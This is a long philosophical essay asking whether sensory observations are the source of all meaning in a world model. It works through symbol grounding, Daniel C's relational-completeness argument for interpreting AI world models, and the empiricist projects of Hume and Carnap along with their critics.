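# Are Observations the Source of All Meaning in a World Model?

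## What does it mean for a world model to have meaning?

A world model is the part of an agent that represents its surroundings and predicts what it will observe. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Some of what a world model contains comes from outside, as when light strikes an eye or a camera. The agent has to infer much of the rest, such as the belief that there is a chair behind the door. Philosophers have long asked what makes an inferred state like this one be about chairs, and researchers who try to interpret the inner workings of AI systems now ask it too. One answer, long held by empiricists, is that every state of the model gets its meaning from how it traces back to the agent's observations.

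### Two sensors and a program

Suppose a room has one lamp and two light sensors. Each sensor outputs 1 when enough light falls on it and 0 otherwise, but both sometimes make mistakes. Once a minute, a program receives the two readings, s1 and s2. It has to predict how often each pair will occur and what s2 will probably be, given s1. Its only input is the stream of pairs, such as (1,1), (0,0), (0,0), (1,0).

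Here s1 and s2 are sensory variables, which means their values come from outside the model. Each value is an observation, and the sequence of observations up to a given minute is the program's sensory history.

Suppose that each sensor reads 1 half the time and that the two agree in 82 minutes out of 100. The program can model this with a third variable, h, which is also 0 or 1 with equal probability, and which each sensor independently matches nine times out of ten. Both sensors then match h with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82 percent of the time. The program can also use the readings to calculate how likely h is to be 1. After (1,1), the probability is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99; after (1,0), it is exactly 0.5. Because the program infers h and never observes it, h is called a hidden (or latent) variable.

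An agent's ontology is the set of variables and concepts into which it divides the world. This program's ontology consists of s1, s2 and h. A rival program could omit h and store a table: 41 percent for (1,1), 41 percent for (0,0), and 9 percent for each of the mixed pairs. It would make exactly the same predictions with a smaller ontology. A contributor to the online discussion *deconfusing ontology in ai alignment* says that ontology is mostly about how an agent factors its models, and offers two toy definitions. If a hypothesis about the world is a program, the ontology is the variables and functions that the program defines. If the agent is a Bayesian learner, which updates probabilities as data come in, the ontology is its hidden variables and their relations to the sense data and to each other. According to another comment there, even a single sensor that flips its output voltage at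 some threshold of brightness already sorts the world into two kinds of situation.

### A number by itself

Suppose h is 1. We would naturally read this as "the lamp is on", but the word "lamp" doesn't appear in the program. If an engineer replaced the light sensors with two pressure mats under a sofa, the same code would work just as well, and we would naturally read h as "someone is sitting down". The programmer could also have swapped the 0s and 1s of h throughout the program, so that each sensor usually differed from h, without changing any prediction. Someone who saw only the 1, without the program or its sensors, would learn nothing about lamps or sofas.

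Daniel C makes the same point about neural networks in *towards building blocks of ontologies*, a dialogue about how to interpret the world models of AI systems. Someone who can see only a neuron's activation (the number it outputs) cannot tell what that number refers to in the world, because they don't know how the network computes it from its inputs or what later parts of the network do with it. Adding the neuron's own parameters does not help, since a neuron with those parameters could sit anywhere in the network. But an explanation of the activation's meaning should not have to include the entire network either, because an activation is useful as a summary of the many inputs that produce the same value. In the lamp program, (1,0) and (0,1) both leave the probability of h at 0.5, and a reader of that 0.5 does not need to know which occurred. Daniel C therefore looks for components whose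 meaning one can read from the component alone, a property he calls relational completeness, and he begins by assuming that sensory inputs have it.

The semantic content of a state or symbol is what it is about, or what it represents about the world. The engineer who wired the room can easily give h content by announcing that h = 1 means the lamp is on, and anyone who consults the program will then read it correctly. But this content comes from the engineer and would be lost once nobody knew the wiring. The harder question is whether anything could give h content without an outside interpreter. Whatever does so is called grounding.

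### The dictionary with no way out

The best-known statement of the difficulty is the psychologist Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which discusses symbolic AI, programs that manipulate tokens by explicit rules. The rules respond only to the tokens' shapes, but the system can be consistently interpreted, with some tokens standing for objects and strings of tokens describing states of affairs. Harnad objected that even a consistent interpretation gets its meaning from the people interpreting the tokens, just as the words in a book get theirs from readers. He drew this objection from John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating characters and gives replies that a Chinese speaker would accept, without understanding any of them.

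Harnad's own illustration was a dictionary. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains characters with more characters, so each lookup leads only to more characters and never to what they mean. Harnad thought this would be difficult for a person who already speaks another language. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts, but they could use a first language and their knowledge of the world. The task looks impossible if the learner has no first language and the dictionary is the only source of information, and Harnad held that this version is closer to the position of a purely symbolic model of the mind.

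One standard reply is that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition, and he sketched a candidate that starts from the senses. A system first forms iconic representations, which are analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensory surfaces, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. These are enough to tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, but not to recognise a horse as a horse, because there are too many icons and they blend into one another. For that, the system needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything likely to be mistaken for one. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features. The system can then attach names to categories and combine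 the names. Given "horse" and "stripes", it can form "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

Harnad's text only partly supports the view that observations are the source of all meaning. He remarks that an icon no more means its object than the image in a camera does. He also thinks that a categorical representation doesn't mean anything yet, because a name that reliably appears in the presence of horses is only a response until it can combine with other names in propositions. In his scheme, the senses connect symbols to the world, and those symbols gain meaning when they start to combine, so the bare reading s1 = 1 would have a cause but no meaning.

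The lamp program also has an advantage over the dictionary, because two of its three variables have wires attached, whereas every dictionary entry is made of words. Much of the parties' disagreement is about whether a wire is enough to give a symbol meaning that doesn't come only from other symbols.

### Five relations called grounding

The word "grounding" is now used for relations that have little to do with one another. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises Harnad's question again for large language models, which learn to predict text and which compute with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of the symbols older programs used. The paper distinguishes five notions of grounding before answering the question.

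Referential grounding links a representation to a thing in the world. The word "Paris" has it, and so, arguably, does a map of Paris, since both are about the city. Sensorimotor grounding links a concept to sensory and motor representations inside the same system. The concept "football", for example, is linked to the movement of kicking, the look of a pitch, and the sound of a boot on a ball. Relational grounding links words to other words, as when a learner picks up "bachelor" by accepting that bachelors are unmarried males. Coelho Mollo and Millière also include in this category theories on which a word's meaning is its role in inference, and the statistics of which words occur together. Communicative grounding happens between people in conversation, when one asks the other to repeat or rephrase a remark until both understand it the same way and it becomes part of their common ground. Epistemic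 grounding links expressions to a store of information. The stock example is MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that took in a patient's symptoms and searched its base of medical facts and rules for a possible blood infection.

They then argue by elimination that only referential grounding answers Harnad. Tying concepts to sensory representations connects one kind of representation to another, without explaining how the sensory ones come to be about anything. If the reply is that sensory representations resemble what they represent, then the resemblance is doing the grounding. Connections among words are not enough either, because indefinitely many webs of words are internally coherent and something has to select the one that fits the actual world. Common ground between speakers presupposes that the speakers' own representations already have content, and the entries in a knowledge base need content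 as much as the words that lead to them. The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), published three years later, keeps this conclusion. One critic, Cojocariu (2026), agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that referential grounding is the only relevant notion, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

The elimination seems right, but it shows only that four of the relations leave a question open. They might still help answer it once something else connects the model to the world.

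Three of the five notions matter for the question about observations. Referential grounding is what we want to explain, namely what, if anything, makes h be about the lamp. Sensorimotor and relational grounding are competing proposals about where the explanation should start. We can set aside communicative and epistemic grounding, because the question about h arises even though the lamp program has no one to communicate with and no database to check. The objection to sensorimotor grounding applies fully here. Tying h to s1 and s2 ties one variable in the model to two others in the same model, so anyone who wants the explanation to stop at s1 and s2 needs to justify stopping there.

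None of this requires the program to have a mind. In a later summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system's internal states can have content even if the system doesn't understand language and isn't conscious. The question about h concerns only this kind of content.

### Four ways to come first

The reason usually given is that sensory variables are fundamental, which Daniel C explains as being "used to derive everything else and aren't derived from anything else". But "fundamental" can stand for at least four kinds of priority, and a variable can have some of them without the others.

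One thing can come first in the sense that it is learned earlier. Children usually learn "dog" before "mammal", but it hardly follows that "mammal" is built out of "dog". Sensing also doesn't always have to come first. A programmer can write h into the lamp program before any reading arrives, and Harnad allowed that some of the feature detectors behind human categories may be innate.

One value is computationally prior to another if a system needs the first to work out the second. The lamp program takes in s1 and s2 and then calculates the probability of h. A pocket calculator likewise registers a key's electrical code before it does any arithmetic, but few people would say that the number seven gets its meaning from that code.

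The evidence that justifies a claim can also differ from what the claim means. The program's only evidence that h is 1 is that both sensors read 1. Likewise, a doctor's only evidence that a patient has a fever may be a high thermometer reading. But "fever" does not therefore mean "a high reading on a thermometer", and the doctor can say without contradiction that the thermometer is broken and the patient has a fever anyway.

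The remaining kind is priority in meaning. A variable is semantically basic, or primitive, if its content does not depend on the content of anything else in the model. The thesis about observations requires sensory variables to be basic in this sense. It is much easier to accept that they often come first in learning, computation or justification, at least in simple systems like the lamp program. The dispute is over whether coming first in any of those three ways makes a variable semantically basic. The calculator and thermometer examples suggest that it does not do so automatically, so a defender of the thesis needs a further premise connecting how a state arises, or what supports it, with what the state is about.

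The main positions differ over what would make h = 1 mean that the lamp is on. Those who start from observation hold that h gets its meaning from the sensory readings that would produce it, and that the meaning of those readings doesn't depend on anything else in the model. Those who start from relations hold that every variable, including s1 and s2, gets its meaning from its place among the others. A third group starts from the outside world. In causal theories, a state's meaning depends on what in the room causes it, and in teleological theories, on what some process of selection shaped it to track. Others hold that meaning begins with conscious experience, so a signal on a wire means nothing unless somebody sees or feels something.

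## What is the argument that sensory variables are semantically basic?

Daniel C gives an argument that could supply such a premise in *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, the dialogue that introduced relational completeness. He published it on 8 February 2025, having written it during a fellowship in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and model the world. In the dialogue, he explains his ideas to Dalcy and Alfred Harwood. Most of it is about how to divide an AI's world model into parts that people can understand. The claim about sensory inputs is the first step of a proof. Daniel C gives a brief reason for it there and says more when Harwood questions it.

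### Parts that keep their meaning

An AI system plans in terms of its own internal variables. If people want it to grow strawberries, they need to know which of those variables, if any, stands for strawberries. Researchers call this task ontology identification. It is harder with a learning system, because the match between its concepts and ours has to survive changes to its world model. Human concepts often survive such changes. For example, someone who learns about the fundamental particles in a strawberry can keep using the same concept of a strawberry.

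Daniel C describes the problem using Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning that always adopts the shortest program that reproduces the observations so far. A new observation can rule out the current program, and, as he pointed out in *What program structures enable efficient induction?* (2024), its replacement may look nothing like it. A concept survives the change only if both programs contain it, so he looks for information that many of the likely programs share.

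Harwood wasn't sure that concepts survive in this way. A person who has studied modern physics still carries a chair into the next room using the old intuition that things move when you shove them. Harwood thought this showed only that the old ideas are easy to use, since modern physics divides up the world in a completely different way. Daniel C agreed that the two ontologies look completely different as claims about what exists, but they overlap a lot. One way to arrive at quantum mechanics is to replace the functions in classical mechanics with operators, and specifying that change takes much less information than specifying quantum mechanics from scratch. Daniel C chose to work with the overlap because anyone who tries to identify an AI's concepts has only today's theories and observations, and the result has to keep working under future theories. A good representation of a chair would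 support the same predictions whether chairs turn out to consist of atoms or of quantum fields.

A neuron's activation does badly by this standard because its meaning depends on where the neuron sits in the network. Suppose the lamp program has a unit that outputs 1 whenever its two inputs, s1 and s2, differ. A 1 then means that the sensors disagree. If a revision elsewhere in the program flips s2 before it reaches the unit, a 1 means that the sensors agree. The unit has not changed, so someone watching only the unit would misinterpret its output.

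Daniel C's remedy is to store the relevant relations inside the component. He accepted Dalcy's formulation, that the relational information should be an explicit variable that other parts of the model can use, instead of something one has to work out from the wiring. But the component should not contain all of its relations. We can understand "A is behind B" for objects we have never heard of, so a representation of "behind" has to include how the relation works in general and leave out particular objects. Daniel C imagines a universal interpreter that takes in any part of a world model and describes, in ordinary language, what that part implies about the world. He asks how little one could add to a neuron's activation and still get the right description.

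### The induction

Daniel C makes relational completeness more precise by saying that a complete piece of information implies the class of sensory inputs, or sensory histories, that would produce it. He compares this to a gas, where a macrostate, such as a certain temperature and pressure, corresponds to a huge number of microstates, which are exact arrangements of the molecules. Similarly, an internal state of a world model corresponds to all the sensory histories that would lead to it, and he takes this class to be the state's meaning. We can call it the state's content over histories.

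He then sketches a proof by induction. This kind of proof shows that the simplest objects have some property, and that anything built from objects with the property has it too.

Daniel C assumes that sensory inputs, the simplest objects, are complete. He then argues that a set of complete objects is itself complete. Each object in the set corresponds to a class of sensory inputs, so the set corresponds to the intersection of those classes. Finally, let f be the full specification of a function, such as the code of a program, that takes sets of complete objects as its inputs, and let x be one of its outputs. The pair (f, x) is then complete, because it corresponds to all the inputs a for which f(a) = x.

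The two sensors in the lamp room show how this works. In any one minute, their readings form one of four possible pairs, 00, 01, 10 or 11, with s1 first. The reading s1 = 1 corresponds to {10, 11}, because s2 could be either 0 or 1. Now let f be XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. A 1 by itself rules out none of the four pairs, because we don't know which function produced it. But someone who has (XOR, 1) can try XOR on all four pairs and keep those that give 1, which leaves {01, 10}. If they also have s1 = 1, they can intersect the two sets, which leaves {10}. They have worked out that s2 is 0 without seeing it or the rest of the program.

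The same procedure works one level up. Let AND be the function that outputs 1 only if both readings are 1, and let g be a function that takes the XOR and AND objects and outputs 1 if either has the value 1. XOR and AND cannot both give 1, so g outputs 1 in two cases. Either XOR gives 1 and AND gives 0, which corresponds to {01, 10}, or XOR gives 0 and AND gives 1, which corresponds to {11}. Therefore (g, 1) corresponds to {01, 10, 11}, meaning that at least one sensor reads 1. The specification of g mentions only the XOR and AND objects, yet the result is a class of sensor readings.

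An object doesn't need a record of every step back to the sensors. It needs only its relation to the objects it takes as inputs, since those already contain the rest. Daniel C finds this the most interesting feature of the construction. He compares it to a game of telephone in which each messenger can fully explain how the current message came from the original one, so the next person in line never needs to question the earlier messengers.

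The step from inputs to outputs seems sound. Any function sorts its inputs into groups according to the output they give, and (f, x) names one of those groups. Harwood restated the step in similar terms and said that, at a glance, he accepted it. The step also deals with one of the problems with bare numbers. If a programmer swaps the 0s and 1s of XOR, the new function gives the opposite outputs, but the new function paired with 0 still corresponds to {01, 10}.

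The method has two limits. First, two binary sensors can produce 4^60 different histories in an hour, or about 10^36, so in most cases nobody could list the class, and the interpretation is possible only in principle. Second, states we would describe differently can have the same class. After one minute, the lamp program gives h a probability of 0.5 if the readings are 01 or 10. Its estimate of 0.5 therefore has the same content over histories as (XOR, 1), although we would naturally say that the estimate is about the lamp and (XOR, 1) is about the sensors.

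### What order do the functions run in?

Later in the dialogue, Daniel C says that he "cheated a little" in the proof. In the example, XOR and AND have to run before g, but the pairs don't record this order. Someone given only the pairs would need a separate plan of the program to know it, and relational completeness was supposed to make such a plan unnecessary.

He repairs this by adding a rule, r, so that each object becomes a triple (f, r, x). The rule takes the objects that already have values, which he calls the context, and any object that doesn't have one yet, and returns true if that object must run first. The idea comes from function calls in programming, where one function can pause to get a result from another. In our example, g's rule would call XOR and AND. Once both had values, it would call nothing more and g would run. The rules for XOR and AND never call g. It then doesn't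 matter which object someone requests first, and Daniel C treats this as the sign that the objects contain all the ordering information. Each rule has to mention only the objects it calls directly, because those objects have their own rules. He later adds a fourth component, u, which holds what an object's relations to its various users have in common.

The repaired version still depends on something outside the single object. Daniel C says that one finished object contains all we need to know about the contexts that could have produced it, provided we know which functions and rules are under consideration. If the model learns a new function and an existing rule calls for it, the same triple might come from different contexts than before, which would change its class. Daniel C claims only that relational completeness is one prerequisite for a lasting interpretation, and that more modest claim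 seems right. The sensory inputs avoid the problem because they don't call any functions, so the main argument about them is unaffected.

### Harwood's question and two replies

Since the induction carries completeness from inputs to outputs, it needs some complete inputs to start with. Harwood asked whether Daniel C had a strong reason to believe that sensory inputs are complete, or was only postulating it to start the proof. Harwood couldn't see how a sensory input could have a meaning in isolation, since two people can hear the same recording even if only one of them knows the language.

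Daniel C calls an object incomplete if adding something else from the world model would make it complete. A neuron's activation and parameters are incomplete, because one could add the neuron's location in the network. He thinks there is nothing to add to sensory inputs. He assumes that all information about meaning must come from the world model, and everything else in the model derives from the sensory inputs, which don't derive from anything.

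This is an argument by elimination. If a sensory input's meaning has to be somewhere in the model, and no other part of the model can contain it, then it must be in the input itself. But this works only if the input has a meaning. If s1 = 1 meant nothing, it would still be true that nothing in the program could complete its meaning, because there would be no meaning to complete.

Daniel C also gave what he called a longer answer, in which he treats the observation itself as a macrostate and the environments that could result in it as the microstates. He calls this class of environments the actual semantics of the observation. The class doesn't depend on who is observing, so he can say the recording has the same objective meaning for both of Harwood's listeners, even if they attach different subjective meanings to it. People who study an AI's world model would still have to make sure they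 interpret its parts correctly, which he regards as a separate task.

### The argument in numbered steps

The dialogue doesn't set the argument out formally. If we combine the short reply with the induction and include the assumptions they need, we get the following:

1. Sensory variables have semantic content.
2. All the information that fixes the content of a variable in a world model lies somewhere in that model.
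3. Everything else in the model derives from the sensory variables, which derive from nothing else in it.
4. Whatever derives from a variable cannot help to fix that variable's content.
5. Therefore the sensory variables, taken together, have their content without help from the rest of the model.
6. If the inputs of a function are relationally complete, then so is the function paired with its output.
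7. Therefore everything else in the model gets its content from the sensory variables, by way of the functions that compute it.

Daniel C states premises 2 and 3 outright, and premise 6 is the main step of the induction. He never states premise 1, but the elimination fails without it. He also never states premise 4, which is needed to infer an order of meaning from an order of computation. In the pocket calculator example, we can conclude that a key's code has its meaning independently of the arithmetic only if we already accept something like premise 4.

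Step 5 also leaves open whether each sensory variable is basic on its own. Premises 3 and 4 prevent the rest of the model from contributing to the content of s1, but they don't prevent s2 from contributing, because s2 isn't derived from s1. So s1 = 1 might have its content only as part of a pair of readings. To show that every sensory variable is basic on its own, a defender has to add the premise that sensory variables don't fix one another's content. The induction doesn't need this premise, since Daniel C is willing to start from whole sensory histories.

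### Histories or environments?

The two replies to Harwood rely on different notions of content. In the induction, a state's meaning is a class of sensory histories. In the longer reply, an observation's meaning is a class of environments, which we can call its content over environments.

We can see the difference by listing the possible situations in the lamp room. The lamp is either on or off, and each sensor is either right or wrong, which makes eight situations. Each row of the table below gives a state of the model, the readings that would produce it, and the situations that would produce those readings.

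| State of the model | Content over histories | Content over environments |
|---|---|---|
| s1 = 1 | 10, 11 | Lamp on and sensor 1 right, or lamp off and sensor 1 wrong |
| (XOR, 1) | 01, 10 | Exactly one sensor wrong, with the lamp on or off |
| (XOR, 1) together with s1 = 1 | 10 | Lamp on and only sensor 2 wrong, or lamp off and only sensor 1 wrong |

We can fill in the middle column using only the program's code and a list of its possible inputs. For the right-hand column, we also need to know how the sensors respond to the room. If an engineer replaced the light sensors with pressure mats, every entry in the middle column would stay the same, but every entry on the right would be about people sitting on a sofa. Storing functions inside the objects protects an interpretation from changes elsewhere in the program, but not from this kind of change in the wiring.

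Harwood's question about the base case has a different answer in each column. If content is a class of histories, sensory inputs are trivially complete. The only one-minute history that contains the readings 10 is 10 itself, so we can tell that its class is {10} without the rest of the model. But this gives the readings no connection to lamps or anything else outside the program. If content is a class of environments, the readings are about the room. It is then a substantial claim that sensory inputs are complete, because someone who has only the readings 10 can't tell which environments would produce them. Premise 2 also becomes harder to defend, since it is unclear how a class of environments could come from inside the model.

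The induction works with either kind of content. We can turn a class of histories into a class of environments by replacing each history with the environments that would produce it, which is how the right-hand column of the table follows from the middle one. This gives two versions of the argument, and a defender has to use the same one throughout, rather than using histories to show that the meaning of sensory inputs doesn't depend on anything else and then environments to show that sensory inputs are about the world. The short reply alone doesn't establish that they are about the world.

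### What Daniel C wrote later

The idea of putting relational information inside components reappears in later discussions. In an undated comment about large systems whose parts interact through interfaces, Daniel C suggests that these systems also need something like relational completeness, with each interface containing the information about its own place in the system. A comment on *Research Agenda* (2025), a proposal for building world models that people can read, makes the point about neurons in nearly the same words as the dialogue. It adds that existing concepts should be able to specify how they relate to new ones, as when someone uses newly learned chemistry to work out the properties of strawberries. The agenda's author agreed that a component's meaning depends partly on its relations, but thought a system of types would probably handle new concepts. For example, once we classify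 a newly discovered thing as a fruit, we can assume it has a taste and contains calories.

In *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov condition* (December 2025), Daniel C asks why we have concepts for some variables and not others, which relational completeness leaves unexplained. The induction assigns a class of histories to every function of the inputs, so a variable that combined half a strawberry with half a table would have content over histories just as a variable for strawberries would. The world model's behaviour doesn't explain the difference either, because one could explain all the model's predictions by treating it as a single black box.

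He proposes comparing several agents. He represents each agent as a function from sensory observations to predictions or actions, and looks for the shortest joint description of all these functions. If that description computes beliefs about strawberries once and then uses the result for every agent, the shared computation is a candidate for the concept of a strawberry, though the agents may still draw different conclusions from it. This gives a criterion for choosing among functions of sensory observations, but it takes the observations themselves as given.

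*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), which Daniel C co-wrote the following March, also starts from observations. Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, scores different ways of explaining the same observed variables with hidden ones. The score penalises unnecessary information and hidden variables attached to the wrong observations. If two agents' models both have perfect scores, each hidden variable in one model, taken together with the more general hidden variables above it, is a function of the corresponding group in the other model, and vice versa. The post relates this to natural latents, a theory that the 2025 dialogue also drew on. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell let two agents use completely different hidden variables, but assume that the agents can agree on how to divide what they are modelling into individual observables.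 Results of this kind can show when two agents with the same observations will have matching hidden variables, but not whether the observations are semantically basic, because they assume that the agents agree about the observations.

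## Have philosophers managed to build all concepts from observations?

One way to show that observations are the source of all meaning would be to define every other concept in terms of them. Several empiricist philosophers have tried, and Rudolf Carnap got furthest, in the 1920s. He made progress with colours and the senses but never managed to define physical objects, and he later withdrew the claim that this was possible. Defenders have since repaired much of his system, partly by setting more modest goals for it.

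### Hume's copy principle

The classic empiricist theory of content is two centuries older. Hume (1739), in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, divided everything in the mind into impressions, the sensations and emotions as we first have them, and ideas, the fainter images we use in thinking. Many ideas are complex, such as the idea of a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, which someone can imagine without ever having seen one. Simple ideas, such as the idea of a particular red, have no parts. Hume claimed that each simple idea first arises from a simple impression, which it exactly represents. Philosophers call this the copy principle.

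Hume couldn't check every idea, so he challenged doubters to produce a simple idea with no matching impression. He also argued that impressions must cause the matching ideas, because they come first. To give a child the idea of scarlet, we show the child something scarlet, but thinking of scarlet doesn't make anyone see it. He said that people blind from birth have no ideas of colours (researchers still dispute this), and that nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without tasting one.

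Daniel C's argument needs a reason to think that the order of derivation is also the order of meaning, and Hume's theory provides one. Hume held that ideas are copies of impressions, and that a copy represents what it resembles. The pocket calculator is not a counterexample to this theory, because the number seven doesn't resemble the electrical code of a key. However, resemblance may not be enough for meaning, as Harnad's remark about the image in a camera suggests. The pineapple example shows only that tasting has to come first as a cause of the idea.

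Hume then gave a counterexample to his own principle. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one. Someone lays out all the others in order, from deepest to lightest, and he notices a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest. Hume thought the man could imagine the missing shade, so at least one simple idea can arise without its impression. He called the case too "particular and singular" to justify changing the principle.

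The missing shade doesn't look like a singular case, since we could tell the same story about a missing note in a scale. The man seems to get his idea from the shade's position among other shades, as someone who starts from relations would expect. An empiricist can reply that the man still worked it out from impressions. If we number the shades, the fifth lies halfway between the fourth and the sixth. Daniel C's induction allows this, because it accepts any function of the inputs and doesn't require copies. So the example counts against the claim that ideas are copies of impressions, but not against the broader claim that all content derives from observation.

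### Carnap's elementary experiences

Carnap (1928) used definitions instead of copies. His book *The Logical Structure of the World*, known as the *Aufbau* after its German title, applied the new logic of Frege, Whitehead and Russell to the concepts of all the sciences. Carnap arranged these concepts in the order he thought we come to know them. A person's own experiences come first, then physical objects, then other people's minds, which we learn about from voices and gestures, and finally cultural matters such as religions, which we learn about from what people think, write and build.

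Earlier empiricists had started with small pieces of sensation, such as a patch of colour. Carnap took Gestalt psychology to show that we experience wholes before we separate out their parts, so he started with "elementary experiences". Each one is everything a person experiences at one moment, with sights, sounds and feelings still undivided. He used a single basic relation, which holds between two experiences when the person remembers the earlier one as similar in some respect to the later one. He then had to define colours, sounds and the senses themselves from this relation.

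His method, quasi-analysis, recovers the qualities of experiences from the pattern of similarities among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology* defines a similarity circle as a set of experiences in which every two are similar, and which we can't enlarge without including two that are not. Suppose someone has five experiences, and that two count as similar if they have something in common.

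| Experience | What it contains | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red patch | 2 |
| 2 | Red patch, bell | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | Bell | 2, 4 |
| 4 | Bell, smell of coffee | 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | Smell of coffee | 4 |

Quasi-analysis can use only the first and last columns. Experiences 1 and 2 are similar, and no other experience is similar to both, so {1, 2} is a circle. The other circles are {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5}. These three sets are exactly the experiences with a red patch, those with a bell and those with a smell of coffee, although the last column doesn't list any of these qualities. Carnap could then identify each quality with its circle, much as we could identify the model "VW Beetle" with the class of all Beetles.

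Carnap's full construction also counted near matches as similar, such as a dark blue patch and a light blue patch at nearby places, so his circles correspond to ranges of qualities. He used the overlaps between circles to narrow these ranges down to exact qualities. He then sorted the qualities into senses by following chains of similarity, which lead from one shade to another but never from a shade to a sound. He thought sight was the only sense with five dimensions, two for position in the visual field and three for hue, saturation and brightness. This let him define sight as the five-dimensional sense, without mentioning eyes or colours.

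Carnap required only that the old and new expressions in a definition necessarily apply to the same things, whether by logic or by a law of nature. The definition didn't have to preserve everything we would call meaning. For example, even if sight is the only five-dimensional sense, few people would say that this is what "sight" means. So even if the *Aufbau* had succeeded completely, an empiricist would still have needed to argue that its definitions gave the source of the concepts' meaning.

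### Goodman's objections

Quasi-analysis works on the five experiences above because they contain a convenient mixture of qualities. Nelson Goodman showed in 1951 that the method can fail in two ways. *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?* (Leitgeb, 2008) explains both in detail.

The method can miss a quality that always appears with another. Suppose experiences 3 and 4 had also contained the red patch. Then 1, 2, 3 and 4 would all be similar to one another, and the only circles would be {1, 2, 3, 4} and {4, 5}. The experiences with a bell, {2, 3, 4}, would no longer form a circle, because 1 is similar to all of them and could be added. Goodman called this the companionship difficulty.

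The method can also produce a false quality. For example, one experience might have a red patch and a bell, another a bell and coffee, and a third coffee and a red patch. Each pair shares a quality, so the three form a circle, but no quality is common to all three. Goodman called this an imperfect community. If we add three more experiences, one with only a red patch, one with only a bell and one with only coffee, we get the pattern in Leitgeb's own example. The three real qualities now appear as circles, along with the false one.

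Carnap knew about such cases. He thought they would be harmless for anyone with enough varied experiences, and that in the remaining cases a real person's thinking would go wrong too. But Leitgeb's theorems show that even someone with realistic experiences is very likely to end up with the wrong circles. Leitgeb also found that no similarity relation among a fixed number of whole experiences can contain all the information about which qualities they share, so a better way of forming circles from such a relation wouldn't solve the problem.

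Goodman also objected to Carnap's definition of sight. Carnap used a mathematical definition of dimension under which any finite collection has dimension zero. He also assumed that a person has only finitely many experiences, so all the senses would have dimension zero and the definition would not pick out sight.

Leitgeb avoids these problems by starting with smaller units. One might be the range of reds in the upper left of someone's visual field over the last few moments. His basic relations, apart from set membership, are that one unit comes before another and that the units in a set overlap in quality. He gets dimension from Helly's theorem. If every two intervals in a finite collection on a line overlap, they all share a point. On a flat surface, three long strips can cross in pairs without all meeting at one point, so we have to check every three shapes. In general, for shapes without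 dents or holes, the number to check at a time is one more than the dimension. Sight, which has five dimensions, is therefore the sense for which we have to check six units at a time in a finite collection.

This is a good repair, but it starts with units already divided by quality, and Carnap wanted to define that division. He made a similar concession in the 1961 preface to the second edition, where he called his single basic relation too artificial. He said he would now prefer to start from sense data, such as a certain red at a certain place in the visual field, and use several relations among them.

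### Quine's objection

Carnap next tried to get from the visual field to physical space. He proposed projecting colours outward along lines of sight, so that each point of space and time would have a colour. He gave rules for choosing among the possible assignments. For example, colours should change and move as slowly as possible, and we may fill in colours for points nobody has seen.

W. V. Quine objected that these rules don't define what it is for a colour to be at a place. We use them to choose the truth values of all such statements together, so that the whole picture is simple and fits our experience, and we revise those values as more experience comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A. Aufbau* quotes Quine's remark that "the canons counsel us in its use but not in its elimination", which means that the rules guide our use of "is at" but don't let us replace it with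 words for experiences.

We can see the difficulty in the lamp room. Suppose we count the lamp as on whenever both sensors read 1 and off whenever both read 0, and otherwise assign on or off to each minute so that the lamp changes state as few times as possible. Then the lamp was on in the second minute if the readings over three minutes are 11, 10, 11, but off if they are 00, 10, 00. The second reading is 10 in both cases, so we can't define "the lamp is on" by the reading from that minute alone. We have to consider the whole history, and a later reading can change our answer about an earlier minute.

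By 1961 Carnap had accepted that definitions were not enough. In the new preface he said that he had gone beyond them, "without clearly realizing it", when he assigned colours to points. He still thought that concepts of things were reducible to experience in a looser sense, but he no longer claimed that we can translate every statement about things into statements about sense data. He had already found definitions inadequate in the 1930s for words like "soluble". If "soluble" means "dissolves whenever someone puts it in water", and we read "whenever" as logicians do, then a stone that no one ever puts in water counts as soluble.

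### Defining new words by their role

The most promising reply to Quine uses a method that Frank Ramsey devised in the 1920s and David Lewis later developed. Lewis (1972) introduces it in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* with the example of a detective who explains a crime by telling a story about X, Y and Z. The listeners have never heard these names used this way, so they learn what the names mean only from the story.

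Here is a shorter story with two new names. X opened the kitchen door for Y at nine o'clock, Y took the painting, and X drove Y to the station. Ramsey replaces the names with variables, which gives the story's Ramsey sentence: there are people x and y such that x opened the kitchen door for y at nine o'clock, y took the painting, and x drove y to the station. This sentence contains only words the listeners already knew, and it implies everything the original story implied in those words.

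Lewis turned this into definitions. T(x, y) means that x and y fit the story. X is then the first member of the only pair for which T(x, y) is true, and Y is the second. Although the story introduces both names together, neither definition mentions the other name, so they aren't circular.

A defender of observations can treat the lamp program's hidden variable in the same way, by saying that h stands for whatever is related to the two sensors as the program's model describes. The mathematician Max Newman objected that far too many things fit such descriptions. The colours in Carnap's physical space can likewise be defined as whatever assignment best satisfies his rules. Carnap considered a similar kind of definition elsewhere in the *Aufbau* but didn't use it for this purpose.

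One difficulty is that several assignments may do equally well. In the lamp room, if the readings are 11, 10, 00, the lamp changes once whether we count it as on or off in the second minute. Leitgeb discusses several solutions. We could break ties by convention. We could accept only "natural" assignments, but then "natural" becomes another basic term. Or we could use just the Ramsey sentence, which requires only that some assignment satisfies the rules.

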